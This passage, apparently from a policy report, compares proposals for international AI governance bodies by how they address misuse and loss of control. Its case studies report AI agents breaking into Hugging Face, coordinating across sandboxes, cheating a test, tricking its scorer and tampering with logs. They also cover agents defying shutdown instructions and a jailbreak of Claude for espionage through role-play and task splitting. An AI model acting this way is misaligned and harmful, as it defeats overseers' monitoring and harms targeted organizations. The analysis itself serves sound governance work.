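Its members were also sceptical of the usual precedents. Nuclear energy involves particular materials and processes, many under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be neither. ICAO works partly because governments can easily tell a civil aircraft from a military one, whereas a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose AI model. This is a problem for Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, which borrows from ICAO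 and covers only civilian AI.

Still, they described circumstances in which governments might want an agency after all:

- Someone might be about to develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain.
- Someone might deploy systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state.
- AI systems might show signs of superintelligence.

The first and third conditions are about loss of control. The second could involve either misuse or loss of control, because a criminal might hide behind an untraceable agent, and an escaped system might have no operator to trace. None of the three covers ordinary misuse, such as a terrorist using a well-known commercial model to make a pathogen, though the advisory body offered them only as examples.

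The functions it imagined for the agency are much broader. The agency could write safety standards, monitor AI systems that threaten international peace, investigate reports of "incidents or misuses", verify that states keep their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. In exchange for accepting red lines, states might take part in joint research, pooling resources as they do at CERN.

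The advisory body warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. It hoped that regular scientific assessments would give them enough notice. But negotiating an agency also takes time. In the body's own example, the rules on chemical weapons took 94 years to get from the Hague Conventions of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and even a tenth of that would be a long time in AI development.

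### A panel that assesses but does not inspect

States accepted two of the recommendations almost at once, committing in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing so far to the Commission on Frontier AI in the 2023 scheme. It has 40 members and two chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its first assessment (2026) describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, and its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is nearly the motto of the IPCC. The United Nations' *AI explained* calls the panel's role scientific rather than regulatory. The panel's members write reports that governments can use, but they cannot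 order a company to hand over a model for testing.

The Panel's members cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, which affects the quality of their reports. Their first assessment found that existing safety tools often depend on limited testing data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Guterres has encouraged experts from the leading laboratories and the safety institutes to engage with the Panel, as the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported, but they are free to decline.

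#### The first assessment

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report covers both misuse and loss of control. It describes the growing circulation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and says that people could exploit AI for fraud, cyberattacks and biological threats. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes its warning that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In laboratory tests, AI systems had already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. When Bengio presented the findings, he said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

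Ressa said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the Panel's members, who come from 37 countries, had included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. This makes the report hard for any government to dismiss as one country's opinion. It probably also makes the Panel slower to warn about loss of control, because there are far fewer past cases of it than of fraud. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may get evidence too late for the decision that needed it.

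#### The brief on loss of control

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released an advance, unedited brief on the incident about two months later, on 21 September. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people's inability to dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition, which also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. An agent that its developer eventually shut down could therefore count as a loss of control under the Panel's definition but not under the older one.

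Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI and others had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. Its second, much more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

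Each lesson calls for a different institution. If poor security were the whole explanation, standards for test environments, enforced by inspectors, could prevent most repetitions. If the training methods are at fault, the agents might still deceive a company even after inspectors confirmed that it had followed every rule. The remedy would then have to come from safety research, which none of the UN's new bodies does.

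The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. It points to practices used in other high-risk sectors, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but doubts they will be enough for more capable agents. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports the Panel's judgment that present safeguards are "unravelling". The brief also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility.

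### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials said its purposes were to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not, and coordinate the governance of AI so that it serves good ends.

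Two of the three are about spreading the technology, so the organization resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative of 2023 more than an inspectorate. The third could include standards against either threat, but its wording mentions neither. The organization probably appeals to many developing countries because they would gain access to AI without first accepting foreign supervision of it. The organization would carry the same risk of misuse that Ho and colleagues saw in their own Collaborative.

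In September 2026 Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing wanted the UN to have the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Chinese government doesn't present its own organization as a replacement for the UN.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments made their strongest joint request so far on the day the Panel released its brief. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement at the UN. The official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

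The official page listed 22 signatories on 21 September. One is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the other 21, including two from Finland, represent 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and China are not on the list, though news reports have differed about France. Few of the companies whose models the signatories want to control are based in the countries that signed.

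#### The threats it names

The signatories begin by noting that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". All of this concerns loss of control. The signatories address misuse only by implication, when they refer to "safety and security" and demand that people develop and use AI in line with international law. The statement doesn't mention criminals, terrorists or weapons.

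Its three clauses are addressed to different parties.

#### What companies should do

The first clause calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks. These tests could help prevent both misuse and loss of control, since an evaluator with good access can check whether a model will help with weapons and whether it deceives people.

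The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies. A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can make the test compulsory, and the clause includes no request for any government to do so. The timing is also a weakness for preventing loss of control, as it is in Hassabis's plan, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

#### What governments should do

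The second clause asks governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The last request responds to a complaint in the Panel's first assessment that most countries cannot examine the most capable models themselves. With this access, a government that depends on foreign systems would at least have someone it trusts to test them.

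#### What the UN's members should do

The third clause, which attracted the most attention, is that UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Two years earlier the UN's own advisers had declined to recommend such a body, so this is a considerable change, even though the signatories ask only for exploration. Their careful wording leaves open what the institution would do. To enable verification, it might send inspectors or only approve the methods that national agencies use. Convening states is a weaker role still. If a company announced that its model could do the work of its own researchers, the institution would call a meeting, and the governments attending would have to decide whether anyone had to stop.

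The signatories chose capability thresholds, whereas Belfield and the MIRI drafters preferred to count computation. Capability is a reasonable trigger for calling a meeting, because governments care about what a system can do, not how much computation went into it. But the statement does not specify who would measure capability, what the thresholds are, or whether a company would have to report crossing one. It also does not assign the institution any safety research.

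Guterres endorsed the idea the same day in nearly identical words. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave small countries' reason for signing, which is that the risks cross borders and so safeguards must too. The signatories stop short of asking for a slowdown, according to the same article.

#### A call that binds nobody

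Signing the call creates no legal duty. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call does not establish an agency, set thresholds or require testing, and that governments would still have to negotiate all three.

Some critics think the negotiations are a mistake. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He says a global agreement would take years, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He calls for enforcing European law and existing laws against computer intrusion now, and for threatening executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions.

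In *Statement*, a response from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) supports the call more but asks every country to act at once. Aguirre wants governments to license AI systems before both development and release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous work (above all recursive self-improvement), and bar companies that don't meet basic safety requirements from their markets.

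Both critics have a good point about speed, since national laws can bind a company this year. The signatories include the president of the European Commission and several heads of government, who could start at home. The critics' remedies work less well against the race between states. Liability in Germany may change how an American company behaves there, but it will not reassure the US government about a laboratory in China. Governments need some way to check on each other for that, and under the third clause they would explore how to do so.

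### The Security Council on 23 September

Two days after the launch, the Security Council heard from one scientist and three company leaders. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes what each proposed.

Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Most designs for inspection leave out concentration of power. A company or government could keep perfect control of its AI, break no rule about weapons, and still use the system to dominate everyone else. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report incidents. The definition has to come first, because one country may treat an agent's unauthorized connection to an outside server as a serious event and another as a software fault. He also wanted international agreements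 to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

#### Amodei's two risks and three areas

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, named two risks. One is misuse, for example to develop biological weapons. The other is loss of control, which could follow if AI capabilities accelerated beyond their developers' ability to control them. He suggested three areas in which countries could cooperate:

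1. They could make narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. They could build systems of evaluation and verification, so that states can assess what frontier AI can do and check whether others are keeping their commitments.
3. They could adopt common global standards for testing models for both loss of control and misuse, together with a system for notifying one another of AI incidents that matter for global security.

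The narrow agreement would address only misuse, because it forbids a purpose that governments can choose whether to pursue. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits its members from developing biological weapons by any means, so the new agreement would add little to their obligations. It could do more if it required governments to make developers test whether their models help people develop these weapons and block that help, since the people most likely to ask for it may be terrorists, who are not parties to any agreement. As a ban on states, it would share the Convention's long-standing weakness of having no means of verification.

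Loss of control can't be banned the way a weapon can, because nobody intends it, and a state's promise not to have an accident would mean very little. A state can instead promise to take precautions, as in Amodei's third area, or give up activities that make an accident more likely, as the MIRI treaty and Aguirre's halt to self-improvement would require.

Evaluation and verification, his second area, could support promises of either kind, but they work better for some than for others. Suppose the United States and China each agreed to test every frontier model for a month before using it internally. Outside evaluators could check the tests, and monitors in data centres could look for undeclared models. A promise not to use AI for biological weapons is much harder to verify. A military laboratory could question an ordinary permitted model, and an inspector who knew exactly what the model could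 do would still not know what the laboratory had asked.

The common tests in the third area would cover both threats in one standard but measure something different for each. A misuse test checks whether the model gives useful help to someone who wants to do harm. Testing for loss of control means observing what the model does when it has a chance to disobey, and a model that detects the test may behave well only during it. A single certificate could therefore be good evidence about the risk of biological weapons but poor evidence about the risk of losing control.

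Notification, like the IAEA's emergency centre, would suit loss of control better than misuse, and for the same reason. It would also help a government when criminals are attacking its hospitals.

#### Altman's standards and Delangue's traces

Sam Altman largely repeated the plan OpenAI had published two days earlier, which included common standards, a system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities. These channels would mainly help against misuse, because an operator who hears of a flaw early can fix it before attackers find it.

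Altman added a rule that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Miotti had asked for much the same in 2023, but he wanted a regulator to judge the evidence. Altman's version places the duty on the companies, and it is unclear who would decide whether their evidence was strong enough.

The fourth speaker, Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue, suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that others can learn from an incident. He also warned against "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and recommended more open-source AI to reduce it. Sharing traces would help with both misuse and loss of control. More open-source AI would spread power more evenly, but nobody can recall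 an open model once criminals have downloaded it.

An article in IPS Journal criticizes the choice of speakers. Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry apart from the member states' representatives, and the Council heard no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South. The Council's peace and security mandate also excluded unemployment, inequality and mental health from the discussion. The author, a former OECD official, thinks the Council should have discussed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and wants the proposed institution to have compulsory risk registries, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body.

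The article's most useful suggestion is the voting rule used under the OECD's convention against bribery, where members approve the assessment of each country by "consensus minus one", so a country cannot block a finding against itself. The MIRI draft has no such rule, and either the United States or China could stop an inspection of its own territory. The article also identifies a problem with membership. International banking supervision works because each country sends an official with roughly the same job, but few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish a company.

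### The Paris call of November

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries backed the resulting "Paris call for AI safety and security": Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

Unlike the September statement, this one was also signed by companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. BetaKit reports ten companies, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which relies on the French presidency, reports seven. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and have ways of shutting their systems down. The evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control, and the results that are not sensitive would go into a public directory.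 This statement addresses the two threats more clearly than the September one, which barely mentioned misuse.

The French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments stayed out. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham and Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part in the discussion. Burnham intends to make AI a priority when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and Takaichi stressed that states may monitor models in different ways.

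### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries missing from these declarations, have been holding their own talks, which began as a measure against misuse. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Both governments can want this kind of nonproliferation without trusting each other.

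By September the agenda had grown. At their summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed on regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the Chinese account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the next round would follow in November. Bessent said future talks might cover both AI agents that nobody can control and cyber and biological weapons held by non-state actors.

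In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a typical warning over the channel to concern an autonomous agent that has broken into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. A warning about an accident can prevent a war, because a country that finds a foreign agent in its power grid may otherwise assume that the foreign government sent it. After a deliberate attack, a message calling it an accident would be of little use unless the other country could check.

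On 10 or 11 November, Bessent announced that the United States had established the dialogue. The two sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

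Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement reduces the chance that a faulty system starts a war, but each government can still attack with AI as long as a person gives the order. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement.

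The two countries continued to compete while they negotiated. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that the military agreement would not affect the competition, and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the limited results of the September summit. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

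## The proposals compared: who inspects, who does research, who sets standards

The table below compares 21 proposals and existing arrangements. The earliest is the 2023 scheme, and the newest include the UN panel and the US–China incident channel. "Both" means misuse and loss of control. "Not stated" means the proposal doesn't address the point, and "none" means it gives the job to nobody. A dagger (†) marks an answer inferred from what the proposal would do, because its text doesn't give one directly.

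| Proposal | Main threat | Inspector | Researcher | Standard-setter | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme of four institutions, 2023 | Misuse and accidents together | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly | AI Safety Project | Advanced AI Governance Organization | By function |
| OpenAI's agency for superintelligence, 2023 | Existential risk, mainly loss of control† | The agency | Developers | Not stated | By capability or compute threshold |
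| OpenAI's standards network, 2026 | Loss of control | None (the network measures and reports) | Not stated | Linked national and international bodies | Between countries† |
| International AI Organization (IAIO), 2023 | Both, in civilian AI† | National regulators for developers, the IAIO for states | Not stated | States, through the IAIO | Between national and international levels |
| Belfield's four institutions, 2024 | Both† | National regulators, later the International AI Agency | Allied partnership† | National governments, then the International AI Agency | By function |
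| Hogarth's Island, 2023 | Loss of control† | Not stated | The Island | Not stated | One permitted laboratory |
| Bengio's network, 2023 | Both, as "rogue AI" | None in the network | Non-profit laboratories | Umbrella organization and a global body | By function |
| Hassabis's three bodies, 2025 | Both | A monitor like the IAEA | A hub like CERN | Not stated | By function |
| Hassabis's Standards Body, 2026 | Both, misuse more prominently† | The Standards Body with US agencies | Companies | The Standards Body | By capability score |
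| Forethought's AGI project, 2026 | Loss of control and dominance by one country | The project | Companies under contract | Members, by vote† | By compute threshold and membership |
| European "CERN for AI", 2025 | Neither (competitiveness and security come first) | None | The centre | Not stated | By research programme |
| Oxford blueprint, 2025 | Neither (dependence on foreign suppliers) | Not stated | A joint project of "bridge powers" | Not stated | By membership† |
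| MAGIC, 2023 | Loss of control | National regulators, while states verify one another | MAGIC | MAGIC | By compute threshold |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Loss of control | National regulators, with a Commission above them | GUARD | National laws, then the Commission | By function |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, 2024 | Both† | An agency for standards and monitoring | A joint laboratory | The same agency | By function and level of risk |
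| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Loss of control | Coalition Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Not stated | Technical Body and Executive Council | By compute threshold |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Both | Intelligence services† | Not stated | Not stated | By actor |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Both | None | None (the panel assesses existing research) | None | By function |
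| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026 | Loss of control | Independent evaluators, perhaps a new institution | Not stated | Governments, perhaps a new institution | Between companies, governments and UN members |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Misuse by non-state actors, later both | None | Not stated | Not stated | Between the two governments |

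Inspection, research and standard-setting are each missing from eight or nine of the 21 proposals. Only seven name both an inspector and a joint research body. MIRI's treaty has the most elaborate inspectorate but doesn't assign safety research to anyone. Bengio's network of many laboratories has no inspectors.

### Division by function

Seven of the proposals divide the work by function, and five others use a threshold of computation or a test score as their main dividing line. Only *Superintelligence Strategy* comes close to dividing the work by threat, with deterrence aimed at governments and nonproliferation aimed at terrorists.

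Division by function has a political advantage, because people who disagree about the danger can support the same body. A government worried about bioterrorism and a researcher worried about runaway AI may both want a laboratory that studies dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues consider merging some of their four institutions. They think the Commission and the Safety Project are an obvious pair to combine, since the Commission could do some research itself or the Project could start summarizing the field. They think the Frontier AI Collaborative could easily take on the Project's work too. None of these mergers would produce one body for misuse and another for loss of control.

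Most of the exceptions involve rivals. The US–China talks began with misuse by non-state actors, and Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop biological weapons also focuses on misuse.

### Inspection methods from arms control

Nearly every proposal that would send foreign inspectors into data centres takes its methods from arms control. The agencies proposed by OpenAI in 2023 and by Belfield, the monitor proposed by Hassabis, and the checks between MAGIC's members all follow the IAEA to some degree.

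Scher and colleagues list the most precedents for MIRI's treaty. Inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, a treaty on nuclear missiles. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. In all three cases, inspectors look for things a government might hide.

This choice suits a ban, because inspectors only have to find out whether someone has carried out a forbidden training run, though it seems strange for a treaty mainly concerned with loss of control. Scher and colleagues compare their limits on training with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which hindered work on larger warheads by capping American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A cap on training would also make it less likely that a developer crosses a dangerous threshold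 by accident. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show only that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will work for AI.

The same methods are less suitable for OpenAI's agency, whose inspectors would have to judge whether a declared system was safe.

The clear exceptions are the IAIO, which borrows mainly from aviation; Hassabis's Standards Body, which borrows mainly from the supervision of American brokers; and OpenAI's 2026 network, which concentrates on common measurements and incident reports. *International AI Institutions* also describes the view of a critic named Stewart, who argues that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material. Stewart prefers the IAEA's advisory missions on physical protection, in which outside experts assess how well a country's regulators have prepared. Such missions would be closer to the IAIO's work than to a search for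 hidden data centres.

Designers have paid much less attention to regimes for handling accidents. The same review found relatively few proposals for emergency response of any kind, and it lists the 1986 convention on notifying other states of nuclear accidents among the precedents that writers on AI had not yet used. This gap is surprising because the field is so concerned with loss of control.

An AI agency modeled on the IAEA may also develop as slowly. The IAEA did not gain its broader powers of inspection until 1997, 40 years after it was founded.

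### Which proposals have laboratories

Joint research bodies are about as common in proposals that name both misuse and loss of control as in those mainly concerned with loss of control, even though misuse seems to call for policing more than research. In the table, five of the nine proposals that name both threats include such a body, as do four of the eight whose main concern is loss of control. The European and Oxford projects also have laboratories, although their main purpose is to make their members more competitive or less dependent on foreign AI.

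The expectation is more accurate for laboratories with a monopoly. Hogarth's Island, MAGIC and Forethought's project would each have sole or nearly sole permission to build the most capable systems, and all three are meant mainly to prevent loss of control. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* also gives one laboratory a monopoly on very high-risk systems, but it is less clear which threat this is meant to address.

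The main reason to give an international laboratory a monopoly on AI development is the fear that competition will push developers to build something they cannot control. A laboratory without a monopoly can serve many purposes, including improving defences against hackers, so it is hard to tell from its existence which risks its founders feared.

This comparison cannot show whether proposals about misuse tend to leave out laboratories, because only the US–China dialogue began mainly with misuse.

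### Misuse by members' own armed forces

Most of the proposals do little to prevent misuse by member states' armed forces. The IAIO covers only civilian AI. OpenAI's 2023 post doesn't mention armed forces. MIRI's treaty would stop armed forces from training larger models, but they could still use permitted ones for cyberattacks.

Some proposals restrict military use, but none of these gives an inspector the right to check what soldiers do with a model. Bengio's rules forbid the laboratories from seeking military dominance. Members of Forethought's project would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of cooperative non-member countries. The reported agreement between Trump and Xi would keep a human involved in major military operations.

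Earlier proposals went further. *International AI Institutions* describes Whitfield's plan for a UN framework convention on AI with an inspection authority, particularly for military AI. Nindler proposed an enforcement agency that, like the IAEA, would have to ensure that nobody used its assistance for military purposes. Carayannis and Draper wanted a convention under which states would give up AI cyberweapons.

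Newer proposals probably leave armies out because governments would otherwise refuse to join. But many of them copy IAEA inspections, which were originally meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and leaving armies out removes that purpose.

National law often has the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems that suppliers offer exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that similar exclusions recur across the countries the paper covers. Rules for these systems are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. An international body that certified national AI laws would inherit these exclusions even if its own mandate covered armed forces.

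### Sorting by function or by threat

The literature review *International AI Institutions*, by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts proposals by what an institution would do. Its seven models are:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilization and emergency response
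- joint research
- distributing benefits and access

The four bodies of the 2023 scheme fall under five of these models because the Governance Organization fits two. The IAEA also fits several, since it coordinates nuclear policy, enforces restrictions through its safeguards and distributes benefits through a nuclear fuel bank.

The review covers only proposals for new international institutions. It excludes plans to apply existing international law to AI and plans in which one country's rules influence others through trade. Hassabis's Standards Body would fall outside its scope because it is an American organization that relies on access to the American market. *Superintelligence Strategy* would also fall outside its scope because the deterrence it proposes needs no institution.

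Sorting the proposals by threat shows differences among those that share an institutional model. Under enforcement, for example, the review includes an agency proposed by Chesterman and a watchdog proposed by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy. Chesterman's main red line is the weaponization of AI, which he defines narrowly as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and more broadly as systems that may be impossible to control or contain. The watchdog would look for unlawful attempts to build AGI and stop them. Both would enforce a prohibition, but inspectors would need access to military bases to find autonomous weapons and to data centres to find attempts to build AGI.

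An emergency body might also be more useful against misuse than against loss of control. Gutierrez, cited in the review, proposes international alerts about dangerous AI systems, modelled on the notices that Interpol sends to police forces. An alert could help banks block a criminal group's fraud tool. But according to the review, emergency measures might be too slow against a misaligned system that is already in use.

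Sorting the proposals by function requires fewer guesses than sorting them by main threat. Six of the table's 21 entries for main threat are at least partly inferences, because many proposals refer only to serious or catastrophic risk. Maas and Villalobos found that most proposals were also vague about the specific features their institutions would need, but a reader can usually tell whether an institution would do research or enforce rules.

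The review suggests that future institutions could combine several models. An "integrated regulator" could coordinate policy and verify compliance, or a centralized body could control both exports and access. The review does not suggest separate bodies for misuse and loss of control. Sorting by threat is less useful for dividing up a design than for testing a finished one by asking what it would have done in a real case.

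### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a shared message board nobody had authorized. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

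In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was in a separate sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the entire test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was a loss of control, at least in the UN panel's broader sense, rather than misuse.

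That distinction was unclear at first. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Between those dates, an observer could reasonably have suspected a criminal group or a foreign government. If there had been one international agency for misuse and another for loss of control, Hugging Face would not have known which to call. This is a practical reason to have a single place to report incidents, whatever their cause.

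#### Who could have known?

The break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing the system, so checks tied to a model's release, such as those in the proposals for Hassabis's Standards Body and in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, would have come too late.

OpenAI's own 2023 proposal would have done better. It called for an authority that could inspect any project above the threshold, require audits and set security levels, and the post does not limit these powers to finished products. The national regulators Belfield proposes would also test models during training. Either the authority or these regulators could have examined the sandboxes before the test began and asked whether agents could communicate from one sandbox to another.

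It is less certain that an inspector would have noticed the hack as it happened. An inspector checking only chip use would have seen approved computers running an approved test. Logs would have been more informative, but the agents tried to tamper with them. An inspector would therefore need records that the agents could not access, which most designs for monitoring computation do not require.

MIRI's treaty would have avoided this case mainly by preventing the model from being built. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, so the limits on training would not cover an ordinary test, which leaves the parameters unchanged. A company could give the same hacking test to an older, permitted model without asking the Technical Body. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling how people use finished models would require more invasive measures.

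#### Who could have acted?

OpenAI could stop its own agents and Hugging Face could defend its systems, but no international body had the authority to order either company to do anything.

The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 and the national regulators in *A Narrow Path* would have had the clearest powers of the proposed bodies. The agency could have restricted deployment and demanded better security, and the regulators could have shut the project down. The IAIO would have been much slower. It could have asked whether American regulators supervised internal tests properly and eventually withdrawn the country's certification, but the hack would have been over long before then.

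MAGIC is the most reassuring of the proposals, at least for outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues want its sensitive systems physically disconnected from the internet, so its agents could not have reached Hugging Face even if they had escaped their sandboxes. They might still have cooperated in secret inside the facility, and only MAGIC's own staff would have had clear authority to intervene.

The US–China channel could have helped if the victim had been a Chinese company. But the American government would first have had to know that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI itself found this out only a week after the hack ended.

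#### Who could learn from it?

METR and Redwood Research learned a good deal because OpenAI let the three investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. OpenAI also set the dates of the incident as 7 to 13 July. Nothing suggests that it chose these dates to mislead anyone, but an investigator with legal powers would have set them independently.

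METR has since called for more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They should also identify what caused the behaviour. If a stage of training had rewarded it, for instance, a stronger sandbox would not remove the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

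The UN panel published its lessons in September, but it cannot compel a company to provide evidence. OpenAI's 2026 network would at least require incidents, including failures in testing, to be reported in a common format. The 2023 scheme's Safety Project might have had the expertise to repeat the experiment, but it could have done so only if OpenAI had agreed to share the model. Hardly any of the proposals include an investigator with a right of access to the training records, though that body would have been the most useful.

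### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude for espionage. The group had tried to break into about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions.

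The hackers pretended to work for a legitimate security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude did roughly what its users wanted, so this was misuse, and making it more obedient would not have prevented the attack.

#### The provider's view

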